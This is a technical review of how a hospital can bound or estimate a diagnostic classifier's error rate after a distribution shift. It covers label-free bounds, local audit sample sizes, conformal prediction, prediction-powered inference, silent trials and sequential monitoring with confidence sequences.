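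| Version of the bound | Coverage, ordinary training | Mean error | Coverage, trained to hide the shift | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points |
| Critic uses logits | 98.9% | 15.0 points | 75% | 9.4 points |
| Critic uses logits, no sampling term | 76% | 8.3 points | 42% | 6.4 points |

For ordinary training, the first two versions held, and when the logit version failed, it was only 0.1 points too low. The drop to 75% occurs because domain-adversarial training suppresses information about which hospital an image came from. A critic that agrees with the classifier at A and disagrees at B would reveal that information, so the discrepancy comes out small even if the classifier makes many errors at B. Rosenfeld and Garg had identified this weakness from the assumption itself. B should therefore ask the vendor how it trained the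 network before relying on the logit version. Even for these networks, when the bound failed it was too low by about 5 points on average, compared with 10 or 11 for the confidence methods.

This caution makes the bounds loose. If a bound is typically 15 points above the true error rate and the limit is 20%, only classifiers with a true error rate of about 5% or less will pass. If it is typically 28 points above, classifiers would rarely pass. The features version is looser because its critic can use more information. For instance, if the features make the two hospitals easy to tell apart, a critic may be able to match the classifier's predictions at A and call nearly every image from B diseased.

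Rosenfeld and Garg also tried giving the critic only the few combinations of features that vary most. Using fewer combinations lowered the bound, but eventually made it too low. Slow, uneven progress in learning to agree with the classifier on source images was a rough sign that the critic had too few inputs. B could use this sign to trade some safety for a tighter figure, but that figure would be an estimate, no longer a bound.

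The coverage of nearly 99% is also less reassuring than it seems, because the cases came from only about 30 distinct shifts, each tested with several training methods. Even if those shifts were a random sample of the ones hospitals face and the bound had never failed, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 10%. The shifts were not a random sample, and only two were moves between hospitals. The published coverage figures pool those two with shifts in photographs of objects and satellite images.

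Researchers who have labels from the target can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for shifts with at least 500 target images, allowing only a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. They confirmed the assumption in 56% of cases for the features version and 26% for the logit version. In the remaining cases, they could neither confirm nor refute it. But a hospital with enough labels for this check could count the classifier's errors directly instead.

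### A fixed safety margin

A much simpler method performs nearly as well as the disagreement bound. Rosenfeld and Garg added a fixed margin to each confidence method's estimate, choosing the margin's size on all but one of the collections and testing it on the one left out. With a coverage target of 95%, average thresholded confidence plus a margin reached 94.4%. Its mean error was 15.0 points, the same as the logit bound's.

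When the estimate with the margin was too low, it missed by an average of 8.8 points. More images from B wouldn't prevent these failures, because some shifts break the link between confidence and accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that their bound's rare failures were instead due to unlucky samples. In support, they found that the failure rate for ordinary training stayed at or below δ over a range of δ values.

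A target of 99% was harder to meet. At that target, the margin for average thresholded confidence raised the mean error to 31 points, and coverage still reached only 97.8%. A few extreme shifts largely determine the size of the margin needed, and a developer may not have seen any shift like B's.

### A flaw in how the critic learns

The bound depends on how well training searches for a critic. If training finds a discrepancy of 8 points when another critic could reach 12, the bound will be 4 points too low for the set of critics that the assumption is supposed to cover, and the lower number will look like a better result.

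Training algorithms adjust a network in small steps that reduce a smooth measure of error, called a loss. Disagreement isn't smooth, since two answers either match or don't, so Rosenfeld and Garg trained the critic with a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that when there are more than two classes, even a critic that minimises this substitute perfectly, with unlimited data, can fail to find the largest discrepancy.

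Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and one kind of image makes up 3% of the source and 4% of the target. A critic that disagrees with the classifier on all of these images raises disagreement by 4 points at the target and 3 points at the source, so the discrepancy rises by 1 point. The best critic would therefore disagree with the classifier on them. But the substitute gives too much weight to agreement at the source, so the trained critic agrees with the classifier instead. With ten classes, this happens for any kind of image that is more common at the target than at the source, but less than 1.8 times as common. The problem doesn't occur with two classes, so it doesn't affect hospital B's X-ray classifier, but it could affect a program that chooses between several diagnoses.

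Marchant and colleagues replaced the part of the loss that rewards disagreement and reran the experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model. Their version found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. They also altered target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. When they altered half of the images, their version found the largest discrepancy every time.

However, for small values of δ, bounds from both versions failed at a rate higher than δ. Some of these extra failures may come from networks trained to hide the shift. These experiments included such networks, but Rosenfeld and Garg left them out when they checked failure rates. Even so, a hospital that asks for a failure probability of 1% can't count on getting it. Marchant and colleagues caution that the assumption behind the bound may not always hold in practice.

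Mishra and Liu (2025) noticed that training the critic could become unstable. They suspected that inputs found in both the source and the target were the cause, so they gave disagreement on those inputs less weight. The resulting bounds were lower, but according to Marchant and colleagues, Mishra and Liu's loss has the same flaw, so a lower bound from it isn't necessarily better. A later section covers similar critics that other researchers use to detect harmful shifts.

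### Ranking chest X-ray models

Most medical studies of label-free methods ask a slightly different question from B's. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, looked at a hospital that has to choose between several models. They tested six models on one task, detecting pneumonia, and one target, a public X-ray collection called PadChest. For each model, the method works like this:

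1. Sort the target images into groups by the model's stated probability of pneumonia.
2. Pretend that every image in a group is healthy, add known sick images from the source, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart.
3. Pretend instead that every image in the group is sick, add known healthy images, and train another small classifier.
4. Test both on labelled source images. If the group really consists mostly of one class, one pretence will work much better than the other. If the group is a mixture, they will perform about equally.

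A model whose groups are mostly pure separates sick from healthy patients well, so it gets a high score. Larrea and colleagues compared the ranking by this score with the models' true ranking on PadChest. When they trained a small classifier on top of each model, the correlation was 0.94 for all three source collections. With six models, that is equivalent to swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking.

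Ranking the models by their AUROC on source data did about as well, with correlations of 1.00, 0.94 and 0.83 for the three sources. The new method had a clearer advantage when labelled source images were scarce. With only 50 for testing, its average correlation for one of the sources was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the source AUROC.

The study measured neither coverage nor average error because the method doesn't estimate an error rate. The best of six models could still miss 40% of sick patients at hospital B. Larrea and colleagues also adjusted the target images so that the share with pneumonia matched the source, which removed one kind of shift. A hospital without labels couldn't have made this adjustment.

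### MOVAL and the problem of missed disease

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what B needs, because its free software tool, MOVAL, estimates sensitivity as well as accuracy. MOVAL adjusts confidence separately for each class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages the results of several confidence methods.

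In one test, they trained a classifier on skin images with seven kinds of lesion and applied it to seven collections from other institutions. The average errors of the estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Estimate of accuracy | Estimate of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, no scaling | 20.8 | 44.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.3 | 24.9 |
| MOVAL | 3.9 | 23.0 |

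MOVAL more than halved the error for accuracy compared with average thresholded confidence, but it hardly improved the estimate of sensitivity.

An example with two classes shows why sensitivity is so much harder to estimate. Suppose the X-ray classifier flags 100 of 1,000 patients and gives them an average disease probability of 80%, while the other 900 get an average of 1%. We would then expect 80 sick patients among those flagged and 9 among the rest, so the estimated sensitivity is 80/89, or 90%. The estimated total error rate is 2.9%, from 20 false alarms and 9 missed patients.

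Suppose that 40 of the 900 unflagged patients are actually sick. The true error rate is then 6%, so the estimate of total error was off by only about 3 points. But the true sensitivity is 80/120, or 67%, which is 23 points below the estimate. An error of only 3.4 points in the average probability among unflagged patients was enough to hide a miss rate of 33%, far above B's limit of 20%.

The 23 points in the skin test may be partly due to small samples rather than to MOVAL, because some of the collections contained very few lesions of certain kinds. One had only two dermatofibromas, a harmless type of skin growth, so the measured sensitivity for that class could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. No method could be expected to predict such a coarse measurement closely.

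MOVAL's results also varied widely between tasks. It can estimate how well a program outlines organs or lesions on MRI scans, as measured by overlap with an expert's outline. Its estimates were off by 1.6 points on average for the prostate on data from other sites, and by 25.5 points for brain lesions on images from 12 unfamiliar scanners. The best combination of confidence methods also differed between tasks, and a hospital would have to choose one without knowing which works best on its own data.

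Li and colleagues report average error, not coverage. They note that unscaled average confidence consistently overestimated performance. MOVAL's estimates were off by 3.9 points on average, but they could have been too optimistic at every institution, at some or at none.

They designed the tool for changes in scanners and imaging protocols, and don't present it as a guarantee of safety. They advise users to check that the labels mean the same thing at both sites and that the patients are similar. They recommend a manual review or extra labels if the estimated performance is below the hospital's limit, if different confidence methods give very different answers, or if the estimated share of sick patients has changed a lot. If the shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness, they recommend labelling a small sample of the hospital's own cases.

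## How many local labelled cases does a sound bound need?

A local audit needs no assumption about how hospital B resembles hospital A, unlike every method that uses no labels from B. B draws a random sample of its own patients, finds out which of them are sick and counts the classifier's errors. The binomial bound requires only that the tested patients and the future ones come from the same distribution, and here both are B's patients. B may differ from A in its scanners, its prevalence or its definition of pneumonia, but the calculation uses no data from A.

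A bound on missed disease needs many labelled cases, because only the sick patients in the sample count towards it.

### Counting sick patients

The cheapest audit is one in which the classifier misses nobody. If it misses a share *p* of sick patients, the chance that it catches all *n* sick patients in the sample is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To support the claim "misses at most 10%" with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 10%:

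$$0.9^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

B therefore needs 29 sick patients. For "misses at most 1%", the same calculation gives 299. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately the number needed.

B doesn't know in advance who is sick, so it has to label everyone in the sample. Suppose that 3.3% of its patients have the disease. Each miss then raises the cost as follows:

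| Misses in the audit | Sick patients for "at most 10%" | All patients | Sick patients for "at most 1%" | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 880 | 299 | 9,060 |
| 1 | 46 | 1,390 | 473 | 14,330 |
| 2 | 61 | 1,850 | 628 | 19,030 |

The totals are averages. To be 95% sure of finding at least 29 sick patients, B should sample about 1,160 people, not 880.

B also has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for 29 sick patients, finds one miss and continues to 46, a classifier that misses exactly 10% will pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%. The next section covers repeated checks.

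The smallest audit is also a poor choice because good classifiers usually fail it. A classifier that misses 5% of sick patients has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. B's own limit was 20%, which 14 sick patients with no misses would satisfy, but a classifier that misses 10% would again pass only 23% of the time. Its chance of passing rises to 62% with 50 sick patients and up to five misses allowed, and to about 80% with 82 sick patients and up to ten misses. At 3.3% prevalence, finding 82 sick patients requires labelling roughly 2,500 patients.

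### What separate groups add

If B wants bounds for five groups at once, each bound gets a failure probability of 1%, and the zero-miss number for a 10% limit rises from 29 to 44. The increase is modest, but B needs 44 sick patients in every group, so the rarest group determines the total sample size. If 8% of the sick are under 40, a random sample would need almost 17,000 patients to include 44 sick patients under 40. B can avoid most of this extra sampling by sampling young patients separately, since it knows patients' ages before their diagnoses.

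B's earlier three-month audit failed in two groups. In the first, patients under 40, the classifier missed one of 20 sick patients. A fresh audit with one miss would need 31 sick patients under 40 to bring the bound below 20%, and collecting them would take nearly five months. Passing is harder for the second group, patients with portable images, because the classifier missed 14% of the sick patients. If that is the true miss rate, B needs about 230 sick patients with portable images for even a 50% chance of passing, and collecting them would take almost nine months.

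### Choosing a threshold from the audit

These audits test a classifier with a fixed threshold. Han and colleagues use the labels to set the threshold instead, in a procedure that produces prediction sets with a guarantee for each class. As in split conformal prediction, each case has a score that is high when the true label surprised the classifier. For two classes, a set-coverage target of 90% and a failure probability of 5%, the procedure for sick patients is:

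1. Sort the scores of the *m* sick patients in the audit.
2. Divide the failure probability by twice the number of classes, which gives 1.25%. The factor of two reserves half of the allowance for a second promise, that the cut-off is not far too high.
3. If 0.9<sup>*m*</sup> is above 1.25%, there are too few patients to set a cut-off, so put "disease" in every set.
4. Otherwise, find the smallest *k* for which a binomial count with *m* trials and a 90% success rate has at most a 1.25% chance of reaching *k*. The *k*th smallest score is the cut-off.

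B then does the same for healthy patients. With probability at least 95%, the sets contain the true label for at least 90% of the sick and at least 90% of the healthy. This guarantee holds for any audit size and any shift, though in a small audit it holds only because step 3 puts the label in every set. A usable cut-off needs at least 42 labels per class, which at 3.3% prevalence means about 1,270 patients. The logic is the same as for the zero-miss rule, because with exactly 42 sick patients the cut-off is the highest score among them.

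If B flags every patient whose prediction set contains "disease", it will miss at most 10% of sick patients. A bad classifier can also meet this guarantee, but only with many false alarms.

The minimum number of labels per class rises slowly with the number of classes, from 42 to 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345. Greater precision requires many more labels. By an exact binomial calculation, keeping each class's set coverage between 90% and 95% takes roughly 550 labels per class, and keeping it between 90% and 92.5% takes roughly 2,550. Han and colleagues proved that, for any method of this kind, the number of labels per class must grow with the logarithm of the number of classes and the inverse square of the permitted error.

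In their test on recordings of 60 human actions, with 149 labels per class, the sets were still 2.3 times as large as those from an ordinary method that used the same labels but had no high-confidence guarantee. Rare classes were a further problem. In a simulation with 345 classes, they drew enough labels to average the required 91 per class, but 59% of the cut-offs remained unusable when the most common classes were ten times as common as the rarest.

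### Using labels to find the weak spots

A hospital with a few hundred labels might prefer to learn where its classifier is unreliable. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split the local labels into two parts. They use the first to train a small "audit model" that predicts whether the classifier will be right about a case. They use the second to set the cut-offs for prediction sets, so that the sets are larger for cases where the audit model predicts an error.

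They tested this on tissue images that may contain tumours. The classifier came from one hospital, and a tenth of the target images came from another. With 200 local labels and a target of 90%, the results were:

| Method | Set coverage, all images | Set coverage, least reliable images | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 89.3% | 17.9% | 1.03 |
| Retrained classifier | 89.9% | 85.8% | 1.39 |
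| Audit model with separate groups | 91.2% | 74.5% | 1.12 |

The least reliable images are those for which the classifier correctly labelled at most a third of the 50 most similar images. Retraining protected these images best, but it gave both labels to at least 39% of all images, most of which the original classifier classified well. With 2,000 labels, the audit model's figure for the least reliable images rose to 87.9%, while the standard method's was still 24.1%.

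The 74.5% is not a guarantee. The method guarantees set coverage for all patients together, on average over possible samples, and one version also guarantees it for groups that the audit model defines. If the audit model sorts cases badly, those groups won't match the unreliable cases. Nine tenths of the target images came from the classifier's home hospital, so the test involved a milder shift than B's move.

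### Stretching a few labels

B has thousands of unlabelled images as well, and they can sharpen an estimate without biasing it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second program to guess the missing labels and a labelled sample to correct the guesses. Let *Z* be 1 if the classifier is wrong about a case and 0 if it is right, and let *g* be the second program's guess at *Z*. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

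$$\hat\theta = \lambda \times (\text{average of } g \text{ over unlabelled cases}) + \text{average of } (Z - \lambda g) \text{ over labelled cases}$$

where λ controls how much weight the guesses get. Suppose that the second program disagrees with the classifier on 9% of B's unlabelled images. In a random labelled sample of 500, it disagrees on 10%, and the classifier is wrong on 14%. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 9% + (14% − 10%), or 13%. The sample happened to contain slightly more contested images than B's images as a whole, so the estimate comes down a point.

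The guesses can be badly wrong without biasing the result, because any average mistake appears in both terms and cancels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions only fail to improve precision, provided that nobody trained the second program on the same labelled cases. The number of labels saved depends on how strongly the guesses correlate with the real errors. If the correlation is 0.5 and the unlabelled pool is very large, B needs about a quarter fewer labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many labels are needed, which reduce to the classical ones when the guesses are useless.

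*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to sensitivity, false-alarm rates and the AUROC. It proves that the estimates are at least as precise as those from the labels alone if the weight on the guesses is well chosen, but only for large samples. With 29 sick patients and no misses, the observed spread is zero, so B should use the exact binomial bound.

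B can also save effort by choosing which cases to label. In an earlier example, the classifier marked a tenth of images as doubtful. Suppose B labels 150 doubtful images and finds 75 errors, then labels 350 others and finds 35. The raw error rate is 110 out of 500, or 22%, which is too high because B labelled a disproportionate number of doubtful images. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10%, or 14%.

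At B, these 500 labels are only as informative as about 535 random ones. If most of the errors had been on images the classifier was unsure about, as they were at A, the same 500 would have been as informative as about 960. The method saves the most labels when the classifier is unsure about the images it gets wrong, which a hospital facing a shift can't count on. It stays valid either way, as long as every image has some chance of selection. If B never labelled images the classifier was confident about, it would miss all the errors among them.

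*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas by selecting cases where the second program's guesses are likely to leave the most error unexplained, then reweighting the results to remove the selection bias. Its confidence intervals are also guaranteed only in the limit of many labels. A hospital that wants an exact bound can compute one binomial bound for doubtful images and another for the rest, then weight each by its group's share of all images and add them.

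### Patients without a reliable diagnosis

All these calculations assume that B can get a correct label for any patient it picks. Hospital records contain labels mainly for patients a doctor chose to test, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 of B's patients are sick and doctors send 70 of them for a CT scan. The classifier misses 5 of those 70 and 20 of the 30 who aren't scanned, perhaps because their disease is faint on the X-ray. The records show a miss rate of 7%, but the true rate is 25%.

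Ulichney and Coston correct for this by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. Their method assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, who gets tested is as good as random. Nobody can check this from the records, and a doctor acting on an unrecorded hunch would violate it. In their simulations, every method they tried became more biased as the influence of such a hidden factor grew.

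It is safer to draw the sample first and then get a diagnosis for everyone in it, though this may mean CT scans for people who seem healthy. Even a few missing diagnoses can greatly change the estimated miss rate. Suppose an audit finds 100 sick patients, 10 of whom the classifier missed, and 15 unflagged patients never return for their scan. In the worst case, all 15 are sick, and the miss rate is 25 out of 115, or 22%, rather than 10%.

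Experts also disagree about diagnoses. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists the usual remedies: a consensus of several specialists, additional laboratory tests or the patient's eventual outcome. When disease is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can greatly distort the measured miss rate. If B labels 1,000 patients, 33 of them sick, and its radiologists wrongly call 1% of the healthy ones sick, they add about ten false cases. The classifier correctly leaves about nine of those unflagged, but each is counted as a miss. A true miss rate of 10% is then measured as 29%.

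Waiting for patients' outcomes reduces such mistakes, but by the time the outcomes arrive, the hospital may have upgraded its scanners.

### Silent trials

B can collect its sample during a silent run, when doctors don't see the classifier's flags. This protects both patients and the accuracy of the labels. Doctors who saw the flags would probably order more tests for flagged patients, and patients the classifier missed would be even less likely to get a diagnosis.

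In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-out past images, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, they ran it on new patients and later recorded who had surgery. On these patients' 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

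The main problem was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before, but adding age and the side of the affected kidney to the model barely helped.

The broken model was useless, but it would have passed a check that bounded only the rate of missed disease, since it missed none of 136 kidneys that needed surgery. If the kidneys were independent, that result would support a miss rate of at most 2.2%. They came from only 45 patients, many with repeated scans, so the upper limit is closer to 6.4%.

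Later silent trials have found smaller drops. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports that a system for finding treatment side effects in clinical notes did somewhat worse on 884 new notes than in tests on old ones. Such trials are much easier when hospitals record the outcome for every patient. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial that predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions, where each prediction could be checked when the child went home.

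Running a model silently doesn't produce labels, and many silent trials do little to obtain them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against diagnoses made on site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says there are no formal guidelines for these trials, and Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants them to become mandatory. In *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap. A silent trial also can't measure how doctors would respond to the output.

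### Can small hospitals afford this?

A hospital that takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year, at 3.3% prevalence, sees 66 sick patients a year. Collecting 29 of them would take about five months, and collecting 299 would take four and a half years. If two radiologists each spend three minutes on an image, reading the 880 images needed to find 29 cases takes 88 hours in total, not counting any CT scans. This is a serious burden for a small department, and a rule requiring a 1% limit would in effect ban the classifier there.

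Exempting small hospitals would be a mistake, though, because they often resemble the source least. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* warns that a model trained mostly at academic centres may do poorly at community hospitals, whose patients, disease rates and tissue processing differ.

Hospitals can pool their audits, but the pooled result bounds only their average miss rate. Suppose that ten hospitals, including B, each audit 30 sick patients and the classifier misses none of the 300. The average miss rate across the ten is then at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. That average is compatible with the classifier missing no one at nine hospitals and 10% of sick patients at the tenth. Hospital B could be the tenth, so without further assumptions it can claim only a bound of about 10%, which its own 30 patients would have supported anyway.

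Pooling helps B only if the hospitals' error rates are similar or differ only in ways that the records capture. Ulichney and Coston's method borrows labels under the second condition and assumes pure covariate shift. When they simulated hospitals that broke this assumption, the bias grew with the size of the violation. Evidence from a real product is also discouraging, since the sensitivity of the commercial X-ray program in Turkey and Bulgaria varied widely between hospitals, although chance may explain part of that variation.

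Small hospitals could share a regional team of radiologists to label a random sample from each hospital. Each hospital could then compute its own bound from its own sample and compare it with an error limit loose enough to test with few labels, such as 20%. The hospitals could also pool their old labels to train the second program for prediction-powered inference. If that program is wrong about hospital B's patients, B's own labels correct for it, and B's large-sample interval is less precise but still valid.

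## How can an error bound stay valid while the classifier is in use?

The bound from hospital B's audit applies to patients like the ones in the audit. A year later, B may have a new scanner or a different mix of patients, which the old bound doesn't cover. B can audit again, but repeated audits need different statistics from a single audit. Doctors who act on the classifier's output may also change the outcomes that B uses as labels.

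### How fast performance can drift

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time. All four still got worse:

| System | AUROC before launch | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope before launch | First 6 months | Later |
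|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope compares stated risks with what happened to patients. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the stated risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other calibration error, a stated risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 83%, and a stated risk of 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 17%. In the first six months the slope fell by 0.11 on average and the AUROC by 0.02, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed little change.

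The loss of calibration took time to detect from outcomes. Staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but a confirmed outpatient diagnosis took two to eight weeks. Missing and late inputs were visible immediately. In the two acute-care systems, these were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These gaps grew before or alongside the loss of calibration and tracked it much more closely than changes in patient demographics did.

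The sizes of these changes may not apply elsewhere. Kopanitsa studied four systems at one organisation and didn't name them or their vendors, so nobody else can check the results on the same products. The link between missing inputs and poor calibration is also only an association. But counting missing inputs is easy, and a similar check on file formats might have caught the switch from JPEG to PNG that broke the kidney model in Toronto. Such checks can't replace labels, because a classifier can fail even when its data are complete and arrive on time.

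### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose that B tests each month's patients for a rise in error, using an ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 1 − 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or 71%. Likewise, if B computes a new 95% bound every month and each has a 5% chance of being too low, there is a 71% chance that at least one of the 24 bounds is too low.

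Recomputing an ordinary error bound as data arrive can make it fail more often than intended, even if each calculation uses all the data so far. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a stream of yes-or-no results and computed an ordinary lower bound on their average, with a failure probability of 10%. The bound failed about as often as intended when they computed it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed it repeatedly as the data grew, the chance that it had failed at some point soon exceeded 10%.

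B could divide the failure probability among its checks, as it did for groups of patients. For 24 checks, this widens Hoeffding's margin by about 44%. But B would have to fix the number of checks in advance or give each successive check a smaller share. The correction also makes the bounds looser than necessary when the checks reuse the same patients, because it ignores the overlap. In the simulations, bounds corrected this way were looser at every sample size than the alternative that Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend.

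### Bounds that hold at every look

That alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at the same time with a stated probability. If *L<sub>t</sub>* is the lower bound after *t* cases and *R* is the true error rate, then

$$\Pr(L_t \le R \text{ for every } t) \ge 1 - \delta$$

An ordinary bound makes this promise only for one value of *t*, which the user has to choose beforehand.

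One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a series of bets. Suppose B wants to test the claim that the classifier misses at most 20% of sick patients. It starts with £1 and bets on each sick patient in turn. If the classifier misses the patient, B's money is multiplied by 1.5, and if not, by 0.875. At a miss rate of exactly 20% the game is fair, since 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, and at any lower rate B loses money on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), a player in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20, however long the game lasts. If B reaches £20, it can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence. B can check its winnings after every patient, because the 1 in 20 limit covers the whole game.

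B can also bet in the other direction, against the claim that the miss rate is 20% or more:

| Claim | Multiplier for a missed patient | Multiplier for a caught patient | If the true miss rate is | Sick patients needed to reach £20, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At most 20%" | 1.5 | 0.875 | 30% | about 110 |
| "At least 20%" | 0.5 | 1.125 | 10% | about 80 |

To get a full confidence sequence, B plays a separate game against every possible miss rate and discards a rate if B's money in that game reaches £20. The lowest remaining rate is the lower bound, and games with bets in the other direction give an upper bound.

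This also solves the problem of extending an audit after an unexpected miss. B no longer has to choose between 29 and 46 sick patients in advance, because it can keep adding patients until the result is clear.

The number of labels still limits how quickly B can detect a rise in the miss rate. B has about 1,000 sick patients a year. It would need about six weeks to detect a rise to 30% if it established the diagnosis of every patient, and more than a year if it did so for only a random tenth of them.

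### An alarm for harmful shifts only

Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build an alarm that responds to errors instead of to changes in the inputs. It works like this:

1. Choose a tolerance, which is the largest rise in the error rate that the hospital is willing to ignore, and a failure probability δ.
2. Compute an ordinary upper bound on the error rate at the source, using half of δ. For hospital A's 275 errors in 5,000 images and δ = 5%, this is about 6.2%.
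3. After each new labelled case, or each batch, update a lower bound on the average error rate since launch. This bound comes from a confidence sequence that uses the other half of δ.
4. Raise the alarm if the lower bound is higher than the source bound plus the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, B's alarm would go off when the lower bound passed 11.2%.

If the average error rate since launch never exceeds the source rate by more than the tolerance, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ. This guarantee holds under covariate, label and concept shift, including when patients change gradually. It requires independent cases, a limit on how much each error can count, and labels that represent the patients B is monitoring. Labels may arrive late, but this delays the alarm. A hospital can also set a fixed limit on the error rate, such as 20%, instead of comparing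 it with the source rate.

The tolerance separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. With a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digits consistently set off the alarm, although a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion. When they added three levels of fog to photographs and monitored the coverage of prediction sets, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the images could have set off an alarm for all of these distortions.

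The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the classifier is safe. The lower bound rises slowly when a hospital labels very few patients, so the alarm may not go off even if the error rate is very high. B's rule requires an upper bound below 20%, so B should monitor both bounds and return the classifier to a silent run if it can no longer keep the upper bound below that limit.

The average since launch can also stay low after a recent failure. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of sick patients for two years, and then a scanner upgrade raises this to 30%. If patient numbers are steady, the average since launch won't pass 20% for another two years. One remedy is to start a new test every month and raise the alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because if new tests keep starting, one of them will probably raise a false alarm eventually. If each test has a 5% chance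 of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to the first one is at least 20 months, or at least 100 months if the chance is 1%.

### Monitoring with few labels

B has many more images than diagnoses. Prediction-powered inference can use the undiagnosed images by having a program guess their labels and using a few real labels to correct for its errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with the alarm above. In the paper's main tests, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

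The limit on false alarms is the same as before, and it holds however bad the guesses are. But at every step, the method needs a real label for at least one case drawn from the same distribution as the unlabelled cases.

In one test, they gradually added noise to photographs. In another, they gave a language model harder questions. The alarms went off at these steps:

| | True average error passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with labels and guesses |
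|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Harder questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

The guesses shortened the delay by 12% to 20%, or 30 to 40 labels. A monitor that used no labels didn't detect the noise in the photographs during the test. The delays would probably be longer in a hospital, because Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit requires more evidence.

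Better guesses gave earlier alarms. On the harder questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five helper models and at step 450 with the strongest. Poor guesses can make the method slower than using labels alone. A labelled case normally counts as 0 or 1, but with the guesses at full weight, an estimate can fall anywhere between −1 and 2. The bound must allow for this wider range, so the guesses help only if they remove enough random variation to make up for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the weight on the guesses as results come in, using only earlier data so that the guarantee still holds.

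### Monitoring with no labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use predicted errors in place of real ones. They train a second model on labelled cases to predict where the classifier will make large errors. They then flag cases whose predictions exceed a chosen threshold and monitor the share flagged.

Suppose the second model flags 4% of hospital A's images. The classifier is wrong on four fifths of these, so the remaining fifth, 0.8% of A's images, are false flags. At hospital B, the second model flags 12%. If false flags are no more common at B than at A, the classifier must be wrong on at least 11.2% of B's images, ignoring sampling error. A confidence sequence for the flagged share turns this reasoning into an alarm with a limit on false alarms.

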